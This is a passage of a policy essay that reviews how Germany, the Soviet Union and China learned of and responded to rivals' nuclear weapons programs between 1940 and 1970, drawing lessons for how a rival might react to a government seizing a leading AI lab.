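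A calculation made in Britain had a much larger effect. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out how little pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. *Einstein–Szilard letter*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts earlier estimates at several tons of uranium and the British one at less than 10 kilograms, light enough for an aircraft to carry. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to check the idea, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and that the material for one could be ready by the end of 1943. Briggs locked the British papers in his safe, and other American scientists took notice only after the Birmingham physicist Mark Oliphant visited. That October Vannevar Bush, who organised the government's wartime research, took the British findings to Roosevelt. On 6 December, one day after the meeting at Ordnance in Berlin,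 Bush's group launched a much faster program.

Frisch and Peierls also feared that Germany might already be building an atomic bomb, and they thought the best response was to have one too. But they based their argument on physics that any competent German physicist could work out, so it didn't depend on knowing who ran the institute in Berlin.

The takeover may still have had an effect, though more on the scientists than on the officials. Szilard and his friends kept lobbying through two years of official indifference because they believed Germany was ahead. American officials came to believe it too. Houghton describes a wartime assumption that the German project was well ahead of the Manhattan Project. The takeover was one of the few solid facts behind that assumption. Others included Germany's head start in discovering fission and its rapid repair of a Norwegian heavy-water plant after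 Allied attacks, both of which HistoryNet lists. The takeover probably added to a fear that would have existed without it.

German scientists gave their government the same kind of warning. In September 1941 Weizsäcker passed the armed forces information from a Swedish newspaper about an Allied bomb project. Heisenberg told an audience of officials and industrialists in February 1942 that the Americans seemed to be working especially hard on separating uranium-235. In June he told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could hardly abandon a problem that many of America's best laboratories were working on. These warnings helped the scientists keep their funding and stay out of the army, but they did not lead to a crash program.

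Each government heard that the other was working on uranium, and they responded in opposite ways. The German army thought a bomb would come too late to matter, while Washington had a British estimate that a bomb might take about two and a half years. If Beijing reasoned the same way, its response to an American seizure would depend heavily on whether it already believed that superintelligence was close.

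The comparison with AI is imperfect. In 1940 nobody had made a chain reaction work, whereas Chinese officials can already use advanced AI models and need much less persuading that the technology is real. On the other hand, Einstein was writing about a government that had already started a war in Europe. Americans had unusually good reason to assume the worst about it, yet the takeover led only to a meeting.

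### Why news of the retreat changed nothing

Britain may have learned in 1942 that Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. Paul Rosbaud, a science editor in Berlin, was spying for MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. According to an American Physical Society article, there is good evidence that he reported the decision that year, but MI6 has kept the details secret, including what it did with the information. The abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* cautions that the main account of Rosbaud's spying, Arnold Kramish's book *The Griffin*, is thinly documented.

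Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) adds that R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, independently reached conclusions that matched Rosbaud's reports, based partly on the fact that German scientists had published their nuclear findings openly. German physicists working in Norway gave similar reports. By this account, the British failed to share what they knew with the Americans. That would fit official accounts that the Americans knew nothing about the German effort until the end of the war.

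Sharing the news might not have helped. To outsiders, the army's withdrawal could easily have looked like progress. The institute went on studying uranium, and Heisenberg had replaced an explosives expert there. His presence on the German side was the main reason the Manhattan Project's leaders feared a German bomb. An observer could learn of his appointment fairly easily but would have had much more trouble detecting the army's loss of interest.

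The Americans were also slow to look for intelligence on the German nuclear program. The Manhattan Project opened its London office for contact with intelligence agencies in December 1943, according to the Nuclear Museum, two years after Washington had committed itself to building a bomb. Preston (2017) describes the intelligence as fragments from many sources, which planners interpreted with the worst case in mind.

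Assuming the worst was reasonable, given how much harm a mistake would have done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that halting the American project while Germany was still building a bomb would do 100 units of harm, and that carrying on would do 5. Halting makes sense only if the chance that Germany is still building is below 5 percent. Take a planner who starts at 50 percent and receives a spy's report that is five times as likely if Germany has given up as if it has not. The planner's estimate falls to about 17 percent, so the planner continues the project. To lower the estimate to 5 percent, the report would have to be 19 times as likely if Germany had given up. A report from a lone spy, whom the Germans might be deceiving, could hardly be such strong evidence.

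General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team of soldiers and scientists called the Alsos mission into Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 the team entered Strasbourg, where several German nuclear scientists had posts at the university. The scientists would not talk, but the mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from their papers that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

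The American project continued. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says its aims gradually changed from deterring Germany to building a weapon for first use, as attention moved to Japan. Szilard, whose fear of a German bomb had prompted the August 1939 letter, came to oppose the project he had helped start. In March 1945 Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, asking him to listen to Szilard, but Roosevelt died on 12 April before the letter reached him.

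## The Soviet response to the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima

Soviet leaders knew far more about the Manhattan Project than the little American officials knew about Germany's uranium work. Soviet agents obtained the British report on the feasibility of a bomb in 1941, and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before its first test. Yet Stalin did not order a crash program until two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. That was almost four years after the first good intelligence, so historians can see how Moscow responded when it knew about the project but had not yet seen the bomb used.

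The standard account is *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University. Holloway interviewed surviving Soviet bomb designers and finished the book before Russia released most of the project's papers. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), he said that the documents released since then would change some details but not the basic story.

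### The British report reaches Moscow

Soviet physicists were considering an atomic bomb before any spy told them of one. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that an explosive chain reaction would need about 10 kilograms of material. They started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, which he and Frisch also used as the basis for their secret memorandum in Birmingham. That February, Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the government to start a military uranium program, though leading scientists in Moscow had strongly criticised the idea. Germany's invasion in June stopped nearly all such work.

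John Cairncross, one of the British spies known as the Cambridge Five, passed the British MAUD Committee's report on building an atomic bomb to a Soviet intelligence officer at the London embassy, and it reached Moscow in October 1941. Roosevelt heard the committee's findings that same month and told Vannevar Bush to explore the idea, but the Soviet government took no action.

Holloway gives two reasons: the German army was advancing towards Moscow, and the report described a weapon that would take two or three years to build. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, also suspected the Cambridge spies, whose material was so good that he thought it might be a trap.

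*Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes more influence to the early reports. It says that Soviet officials had assumed nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and that the reports made them more interested in their own nuclear scientists. Both accounts may be right, since officials can become interested in physicists without funding them.

### What Flerov inferred from silent journals

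The physicist Georgy Flerov worked out from published journals alone that a secret program existed. In 1940 he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. After the German invasion he became an air force lieutenant, and in his spare time he looked for new uranium research in foreign journals. According to the biographical article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that the papers, which had appeared regularly before the war, had stopped. He concluded that foreign governments had classified the work because they were trying to build a bomb.

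The silence was an index in Jervis's sense, because no country could keep its uranium research secret and go on publishing it. But physicists might also have dropped uranium because the war had given them other jobs, as it had in the Soviet Union. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 90 percent chance the journals would stop publishing uranium research if there was a secret project and a 30 percent chance if there was not. The silence would then be three times as likely with a project as without one, so a reader who started at even odds would end up 75 percent sure of a project. Flerov's evidence was probably somewhat stronger than this, because American physicists had stopped publishing on uranium before their country entered the war.

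Flerov first wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov did not reply, so in April 1942 Flerov wrote to Stalin. He warned that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work at home. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Flerov had interpreted the evidence correctly, but nobody can show that his letter influenced the government.

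### A small laboratory, 1942 to 1945

By September 1942 Stalin had also received intelligence about German work on a bomb, from a source other than the Cambridge spies. On the 28th he signed an order that restarted uranium research. *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence* (1942), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, committed him to little. (The committee was Stalin's war cabinet, not a Ukrainian body.) It told the Academy of Sciences to set up one nuclear laboratory, to separate enough uranium-235 for physics experiments, and to report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. One factory was to build a laboratory centrifuge.

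The government put Kurchatov in charge of the bomb project early in 1943. He was reluctant at first, because he doubted that a bomb could be built in time for the war and had been doing useful work protecting ships from mines. The intelligence impressed him more than it had impressed Beria. After reading the MAUD report in late 1942, he concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

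He could not tell those colleagues how he knew. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) description of Holloway's book, he suggested promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and the scientists then did the work themselves. Some came to think highly of his intuition.

On 29 September 1944, Igor Kurchatov, the director of the Soviet nuclear program, told Beria that foreign governments had concentrated scientists and engineers on uranium on a scale new to the history of science. He called the Soviet position "completely unsatisfactory" and asked for an effort worthy of a great state (Kurchatov 1944, *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). Soviet mines produced 2 tons of uranium ore concentrate that year, according to Chernyshev (2025), a history by a scientist at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov.

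Beria took over the project at the end of 1944, and it began to move faster, but it was still small. In May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked Stalin for 400 more people at Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project then employed at most about 1,000 people, roughly as many as the German one.

### What the spies delivered

The best intelligence came from inside Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had joined the British atomic project, moved there in 1944. He told Moscow that plutonium atoms split on their own so often that a simple bomb design would fail. Designers would instead have to surround the plutonium with explosives and compress it with an inward shock wave, a method called implosion. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they could not have discovered the problem themselves.

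Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist who was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence, supplied information on implosion independently of Fuchs. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, an engineer, also passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Historians did not identify him for some 70 years. Having several agents at one site should have eased Beria's fear of a trap, because the Americans would have had to feed consistent lies to all of them.

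By the summer of 1945, Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July (the test took place on 16 July) and expected an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still saw no need to speed up their own program, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and a KGB officer later blamed this on Beria's doubts.

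### Potsdam and Hiroshima

On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam Conference, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman recalled him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, heard only a thank-you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered a nod.

Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam, including Molotov, wrote in their memoirs that Stalin spoke afterwards of speeding up the Soviet project or of American plans to use the bomb to shape the peace. If they remembered correctly, news of a successful test was enough to make him respond. Holloway's evidence suggests that Hiroshima was the more likely trigger. The Soviet Union was preparing to attack Japan and wanted to join the war before it ended, since it would otherwise lose the territory and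 rights its allies had promised. If Stalin had expected the Americans to end the war with the new weapon, he would have had reason to attack sooner. But he kept to his timetable after Potsdam, and brought the attack forward by 48 hours only after the Americans bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Stalin ordered a crash program on 20 August 1945. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1945) created a Special Committee of nine under Beria, with Kurchatov and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa as its scientists, and gave it authority over everything from prospecting to building the bomb. The committee had its own staff and its own account at the State Bank. A new agency, the First Main Directorate, would run the laboratories and factories, and no outsider could ask about its work without permission. Beria's committee had ten days to propose which existing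 institutes and plants the directorate should take over.

Stalin's answer to a foreign program included a seizure of his own, though the Soviet state already owned everything. The last clause of his order also called for more spying, telling Beria to organise foreign intelligence on the uranium industry and atomic bombs. That November, *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (Beria, 1945) reported on efforts to get information from the Danish physicist.

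The decree came only 27 days after Truman's remark, so officials may have begun planning at Potsdam, but no document from those weeks confirms this or rules it out.

### From a laboratory to an industry

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. The country had lost about 27 million people, and much of its European territory lay in ruins.

| | Around the end of the war | After the decree |
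|---|---|---|
| **People in the project** | About 1,000 or fewer (early 1945) | More than 600,000 (1951) |
| **Research institutes** | 20 (early 1946) | 112 (1951) |
| **Uranium** | 7 tons of ore concentrate mined at home (1945) | A supply equal to 86 percent of the American one (1949) |

The figure of 600,000 people comes from official statistics that Holloway cites. About half searched for or mined uranium, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe, and more than 200,000 worked in construction. Chernyshev counts only 63,208 people in 1951, presumably because he leaves out most of the miners and builders. Both figures far exceed what Kurchatov had asked for in May 1945.

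Spending is harder to compare, because the government stopped limiting it in the usual way. In *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov describe the rules for the secret new bomb laboratory in the town of Sarov. The laboratory could put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates and pay whatever they cost. Sarov disappeared from published maps, and official papers called the bombs jet engines.

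Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor on 25 December 1946, four years after the Americans started theirs. It held about 35 tons of uranium metal and 13 tons of uranium dioxide. A much larger reactor in the Urals, which prisoners helped to build, began operating in June 1948 to make plutonium. Technical trouble later shut it down for a long time. Workers finished the plutonium parts for the first bomb in August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested it in Kazakhstan on the 29th. The explosion was equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT.

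### How the Americans misjudged the date

American intelligence was now trying to read a secret Soviet program, and did it badly. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts:

| Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
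| 24 August 1949 | No change |

The last forecast came five days before the test. With three years of extra work, the analysts had become more precise and less accurate.

The analysts' main error was to conclude from prewar geological surveys that Moscow had little uranium of its own. The United States and Britain had already bought up the rich ores outside Soviet territory. Better evidence came in January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied that Soviet plants could make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore for this, so they kept their estimate.

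They also based their estimates of the Soviet timetable on the American project. Steury points out that this comparison left out the help Soviet scientists had from spies, from German specialists and from knowing that a bomb could work.

One accurate report may have made the American forecast worse. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, an American intelligence paper, mentions that the slow pace of the work had alarmed the top of the Soviet leadership in mid-1947. The project was indeed late. Its first target had been 1947, and a 1946 plan called for a test by January 1948. But the Americans did not know those dates, and the project was still nearly four years ahead of their forecast.

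### Why Stalin waited

Wartime scarcity explains much of the delay. In October 1941 and again in the autumn of 1942, tanks took priority over a bomb that might be ready in several years. Scarcity explains less about the summer of 1945. Beria and Kurchatov still asked for only 400 people after the war in Europe had ended. The country was hardly richer in August than it had been in May, yet Stalin now put the bomb ahead of almost everything else.

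Distrust of the intelligence also mattered, and it went beyond Beria. Holloway's *Stalin and Intelligence* shows that Stalin was wary of what his services told him about the bomb, as he had been of their warnings of a German invasion. This distrust continued after Hiroshima. In 1949 Beria asked a physicist who had watched an American test three years earlier whether the Soviet explosion had looked the same. Still, distrust explains the size of the Soviet effort better than its existence, since Stalin believed the reports enough to found a laboratory and Kurchatov believed them completely.

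The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb worked, which intelligence reports could not do. The explosion was about three times as powerful as the one Soviet agents had predicted for the July test. The bombing also showed that the Americans would use such a weapon, and it made both facts known worldwide at once. According to Holloway in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, the Soviet leadership saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union.

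Although Stalin did not expect an American attack, he feared that Washington would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the postwar settlement, according to the review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. That fear depended on other governments knowing about the bomb, because a secret weapon gives its owner no leverage in a negotiation. This is perhaps the best reason to think that the public use of the bomb moved Stalin in a way that years of secret reports had not.

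Truman's advisers had recommended telling Stalin at Potsdam that the United States was building a bomb and knew the Soviets were too, but Truman said less. Holloway thinks following their advice would have been wiser and might have left less bitterness, but that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway and would probably have heard the news as a threat. The two governments then had no serious discussion of the bomb until June 1946, when talks opened on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control.

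### How much time spying saved

The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies saved Soviet scientists about two years. Russian participants have argued about this for decades, partly because credit for the bomb is at stake. *Soviet scientists speak out* records that when the KGB claimed espionage had produced the bomb, Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov rejected this and pointed to Soviet nuclear physics before 1941.

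Holloway takes the middle position that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly. Goncharov and colleagues write that because the designers had decided to copy the American bombs, they could start on detailed designs before the laboratories were finished. They still had to run the experiments to check everything the spies had sent.

Chernyshev considers intelligence most important until 1945 and Soviet work more important afterwards. He also argues that an earlier crash program would hardly have produced a bomb sooner, because the country had no uranium. This is only partly convincing, because uranium was scarce partly because nobody had made finding it a priority. Once Stalin did, prospectors found more than 50 deposits at home and in Eastern Europe.

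The uranium shortage limits how much time the spies can have saved. A bomb needs both a design and plutonium, and the plutonium parts were not ready until August 1949, the month of the test. The stolen design therefore saved time only if a Soviet design would have been finished later than that. Soviet designers tested an improved plutonium bomb in 1951, which fits the two-year estimate, though they might have finished it sooner if they had needed it for the first test.

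In May 1945 Khariton helped find about 100 tons of uranium in Germany. Kurchatov later told him that this had saved a year, according to Holloway, or several years, according to Chernyshev, so exact figures deserve little weight.

### The hydrogen bomb and a public announcement

Moscow's response to the hydrogen bomb began in the same way. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas for this weapon, which uses an atomic bomb as its trigger and is far more powerful. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the design and gave the intelligence to only one of them. In the summer of 1949 the physicists recommended going ahead. Beria, busy with the first atomic test, did nothing, even in the five months after the test succeeded.

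On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them in late February. In his covering letter, Beria wrote that the enemy seemed about to get a new and very powerful weapon and that the Soviet Union needed it too, despite the difficulty and expense.

Nobody had built a hydrogen bomb when Stalin signed. The Americans did not test a full-scale one until November 1952, and Soviet officials were not sure what that test had been. They paid it only limited attention because they did not know how powerful it was.

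The Soviet case supports only a narrow lesson. Moscow learned of the Manhattan Project in secret and responded by spying and running a small research effort, then began a crash program after the Americans used the bomb. In 1950, Truman's public announcement of work on the hydrogen bomb was enough to prompt a crash program, though by then everyone had seen what a smaller nuclear weapon could do. A government seizure of a famous AI company would also be public, so Truman's announcement may be a better guide to it than the secret years of the Manhattan Project.

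### Why a rival might not wait in AI

Chinese officials can use frontier models themselves, so they have already seen part of the demonstration, though not superintelligence. Their position is perhaps closer to that of the Soviets in early 1950 than in 1942, because they know that the technology works but have to guess how powerful the next version will be.

Stalin also risked little by responding late. The United States had 6 atomic bombs in 1945 and 32 in 1947, by Chernyshev's figures. Stalin expected no major war for perhaps 20 years, and a later study at Sarov found that even the roughly 1,000 American bombs of 1953 could not have won such a war. If Beijing believed that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage within months, waiting for proof would look reckless. Leaders who doubted this could wait as Stalin did, and they have some reason to doubt it because AI companies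 have a commercial interest in making bold predictions.

A government that seized a lab might never demonstrate its best model publicly. It could keep the model under guard and use it for research or intelligence without disclosing its capabilities. Foreign observers would have to judge the program by its size and secrecy, or by a halt in published research like the one Flerov noticed. Spies might learn more, depending on how well the lab was guarded.

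Supply shortages could also force an early start. A rival short of advanced chips is in much like the Soviet position on uranium, and new chip factories take years to build. Its government might start building them long before deciding whether to race, to keep the option open. US officials would find it hard to distinguish this from a crash program.

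## China's 1955 nuclear decision and the Two Bombs, One Satellite program

Between 1955 and 1970, China built an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb, missiles to carry them and a satellite. The effort was called Two Bombs, One Satellite, and the Chinese word translated as "bombs" also covers missiles. China was the weaker rival, and its leaders still cite the program when they explain how to catch up in a technology that foreigners control.

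The standard English-language account is John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988). Shen and Xia corrected parts of it in *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012), using Chinese and Russian archives.

### The meeting of 15 January 1955

On 15 January 1955 Mao Zedong and other senior leaders of the Communist Party met to discuss uranium. Prospectors had recently made promising finds in Liaoning, in the northeast, and Guangxi, in the south. The minister of geology, Li Siguang, briefed the leaders along with his deputy, Liu Jie, and Qian Sanqiang, who ran the Academy of Sciences' physics institute. According to the Nuclear Museum, Qian had studied in Paris for more than a decade under the physicists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie.

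Mao said that the leadership had been too busy to deal with nuclear weapons and now had to. He said that China must succeed since the Soviet Union was helping, and that it could succeed even on its own. The meeting approved a weapons program code-named 02, and the defence minister sent Mao a formal plan five weeks later.

Mao had wanted a bomb for some time. In August 1946 he called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, but the party's secret service then began recruiting Chinese rocket and nuclear scientists living abroad. In early 1950 Stalin showed him a film about the first Soviet bomb to show how well Soviet weapons could protect China. Shen and Xia think the film made Mao more determined to have his own. In October 1954 he asked Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, for help. Khrushchev, caught by surprise, replied that China did not need a nuclear program because Soviet weapons already protected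 it, and offered a small research reactor.

On 17 January 1955, two days after the meeting, Moscow announced nuclear aid for peaceful purposes to China and several East European countries. Shen and Xia suggest that the meeting led to the announcement. The reverse seems at least as likely, because Mao was already talking about Soviet help on the 15th.

The peaceful label hid the weapons program well. On 31 January, the premier, Zhou Enlai, told China's cabinet about the Soviet offer and said that China had to master atomic energy for peace or war (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session*, 1955). He also announced a national petition against atomic weapons, which villagers could join by a show of hands. A foreign observer who took the petition as evidence of Chinese intentions would have been badly misled, because the party had decided to build a bomb two weeks earlier.

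### Which threats came first

Many accounts explain the decision as a response to American nuclear threats, but the best-known threat came afterwards.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1953 | The Korean War ends in an armistice |
| 3 September 1954 | Chinese artillery shells Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan |
| 12 September 1954 | The American Joint Chiefs recommend a nuclear attack on China; President Eisenhower refuses |
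| October 1954 | Mao asks Khrushchev for help |
| **15 January 1955** | **Party leaders approve the weapons program** |
| 29 January 1955 | Congress authorises Eisenhower to use force to defend Taiwan |
| March 1955 | Eisenhower publicly threatens China with nuclear strikes |

In *The Taiwan Strait Crisis 1954-58*, Kulacki (2020) describes the March threat as an attempt to stop the shelling and deter an attack on Taiwan. The threat came two months after China's nuclear decision, too late to have influenced it. The Joint Chiefs' advice came earlier, but Beijing had no obvious way of learning about it.

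The Korean evidence is also weaker than it looks. In May 1953 the Eisenhower administration agreed in principle to consider using nuclear weapons if the armistice talks failed. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles later claimed to have passed a warning to Beijing through Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru. Nehru denied it, and the American records of their meeting support him.

Mao still had good reason to be afraid. His troops had fought the Americans for almost three years, and in late 1954 they were shelling islands held by the US-backed Nationalist government on Taiwan. Chansoria, an Indian analyst, writes that for several months in 1955 China's leaders took the possibility of a pre-emptive American nuclear strike seriously. But she adds that their beliefs about power and national humiliation might well have led them to build a bomb even without these crises.

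Mao wanted a bomb partly out of fear, but he acted in January 1955 because the uranium finds and the Soviet offer together made a program practical. A rival may therefore start a major program without any new provocation.

### What Moscow gave

Soviet help to China grew when Khrushchev needed political support. In June 1957 he defeated colleagues who had tried to remove him, and Mao quickly took his side. On 15 October the two governments signed a weapons accord in which the Soviets promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for a uranium enrichment plant, the uranium gas to start it, and sample missiles.

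Lewis and Xue thought Moscow had promised full assistance in the winter of 1955–56 because it needed Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia reject this. They found that in July 1956 Moscow itself proposed to give up its investment in the Chinese mines and let China run them, which would be unlikely if it badly needed the ore.

China's own contribution was mostly people. In April 1956 the party ordered ministries and provinces to hand over 1,895 officials and technicians and 5,055 workers in two groups, one by May and the other by July. With new graduates, the total came to just over 10,000. The physics institute alone grew from about 60 specialists to 6,000 between May 1957 and November 1959. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet experts in the nuclear ministry, but the figure in Russian sources is 640.

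The Soviet Union never meant to share its best work with China. Soviet experts could lecture only on a 1951 bomb design, and each could discuss only the part he had worked on. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's weapons research, concluded that the Soviets wanted to stay safely ahead.

### How Beijing read the withdrawal

In August 1958 China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow, which feared that Mao would drag it into a war with the United States. Chinese officials then delayed handing over an unexploded American Sidewinder missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study, and it arrived with a crucial part missing.

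Khrushchev began to stall. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for the model bomb, then complained that the storeroom was not secure enough. By one Russian account, the model and its papers sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year. On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote that it was suspending delivery because the West might break off talks on a nuclear test ban if Western governments found out. Moscow proposed to reconsider in two years.

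Moscow had mixed motives, as a government seizing a lab might. The test-ban talks were a real reason, but Khrushchev had also lost confidence in Mao. Chinese leaders saw only the second motive. They named their first bomb 596, after the year and month of the letter. In July 1960, Nie told Mao that the Soviet stranglehold on key technology was infuriating but might push China to develop its own.

By late August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear experts had left, some taking blueprints with them. Of the 30 industrial projects that Moscow had promised to help build, nine were complete, and nine others had to close for lack of equipment and materials. Zhou had planned in 1959 for eight years of work on a bomb, but China tested one in just over five.

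Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the program and may have strengthened Mao's resolve, but that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier aid. The Publishers Weekly review of Lewis and Xue's *China Builds the Bomb* stresses that the Chinese did most of the work without foreign help. These claims are compatible because the Soviets supplied the foundations of an industry that the Chinese had to finish.

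Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet diplomat in Beijing, later called Moscow's refusal to supply a model bomb a blunder. He thought it came too late to stop the Chinese program and left Moscow with no influence over it. An earlier refusal might have done more, although Mao had said in 1955 that China would go ahead alone if it had to.

### Carrying on through the famine

The Soviet experts left during the worst famine in Chinese history. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, writes that Mao's political campaigns killed tens of millions of people, most of them in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, his attempt to industrialise China in a few years. In July 1958, at the start of that campaign, official guidelines had given nuclear weapons priority over other construction projects, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*.

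In 1961 and 1962 senior officials disagreed about whether to continue the program. Some wanted to stop or slow down, arguing that a starving country needed its steel, money and engineers elsewhere. One supporter of the program boasted that China would build the bomb even if its people had to pawn their trousers. The Nuclear Museum attributes this remark to Mao, though most accounts attribute it to the foreign minister, Chen Yi.

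Mao had faced a milder version of this choice in April 1956, when he told the Politburo that generals who really wanted an atomic bomb should accept a smaller military budget. Defence took 30 percent of state spending, and he wanted to cut that to about 20 percent so that China could build factories before weapons.

On 16 July 1961, the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party (1961) put the nuclear program's priority into practice by ordering other ministries to give the nuclear ministry 86 senior scientists and engineers, 14 factory and mine directors or party secretaries, and 78 other officials. The coal ministry had to provide an experienced team of shaft miners. The nuclear ministry also got two technical schools, several instrument factories, about 50 doctors and medical researchers, the use of a Beijing hospital, a large sanatorium and its own account for medicines. All its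 freight would travel as secret military cargo.

These numbers are tiny compared with the 10,000 people of 1956, or the hundreds of thousands in the Soviet program. By 1961 China was short of people who knew how to run a mine or a precision workshop, and each one the nuclear ministry took was lost to another part of a collapsing economy.

The total cost is uncertain. *The day China entered nuclear age* (2014) puts it at about 2.8 billion yuan, roughly double what China spent on the Korean War. It takes this from a magazine published by a state-owned weapons company and does not explain what the figure includes.

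### Zhou Enlai's committee

In November 1962 the leadership settled the argument by creating a special committee of fifteen, made up of Premier Zhou, who led it, seven vice premiers and seven ministers. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang 2024) says the committee was meant to speed up the first test. The nuclear ministry depended on factories that answered to other ministries, each with its own production targets. The committee brought together the officials who could overrule those targets.

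Zhou supervised the details himself. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel, describes a telephone line between Zhou's office and the test site, and code words that called the bomb "Miss Qiu" and the tower her dressing table. Only eight people knew the planned date.

In September 1964 the committee debated whether to test that autumn or the following spring. Zhou also gave Mao the option of waiting until China had built a second set of nuclear bases. An attack was a real danger, since American officials had discussed destroying China's nuclear plants before they could produce a weapon. Mao preferred to test early, arguing that the bomb would scare people. China exploded it on 16 October, on top of a 102-metre tower in the Xinjiang desert.

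### The hydrogen bomb and the satellite

China had begun work on the hydrogen bomb before its atomic bomb was ready. Liu Jie, who by then ran the nuclear ministry, had realised that Moscow would never share this technology and that the theory would take years. In December 1960 the ministry set up a separate group for the work, which grew to nearly 40 people, to avoid distracting the atomic bomb's designers.

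The designers also tried to learn about foreign programs from published sources, without spies. Zhang describes how one of them, Zhou Guangzhao, brought a pile of magazines to a workshop and pointed out that many nuclear missiles in the photographs were long cylinders. The Soviet design his colleagues were studying was a sphere, so he concluded that a true hydrogen bomb must work differently. Others borrowed every issue of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library and read them. They found only a sentence crediting the American bomb to a brilliant idea of the physicist Edward Teller, with no hint of what it was.

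Chinese physicists found their own workable design for a hydrogen bomb in Shanghai in late 1965. They tested the principle on 28 December 1966 and a full-scale bomb on 17 June 1967, 32 months after China's first atomic test. No other country has moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb so quickly. China launched its first satellite on 24 April 1970.

By then the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the party and the educated classes, had reached the program's staff. The political protection that had let the program survive a famine did not reliably protect its scientists. In 1968 attackers beat the missile expert Yao Tongbin to death, according to the encyclopedia article *Two Bombs, One Satellite*.

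### Threat, status or independence

Historians offer three main explanations for the program: a response to American threats, a bid for status, and a wish to be independent of Moscow.

Mao himself gave security as a reason for building the bomb, telling the Politburo in April 1956 that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing." The government's statement after the 1964 test also said that China had built the bomb to protect its people from American nuclear threats. Mao's remark is better evidence because he made it in private, whereas a government would say this publicly whatever its motive.

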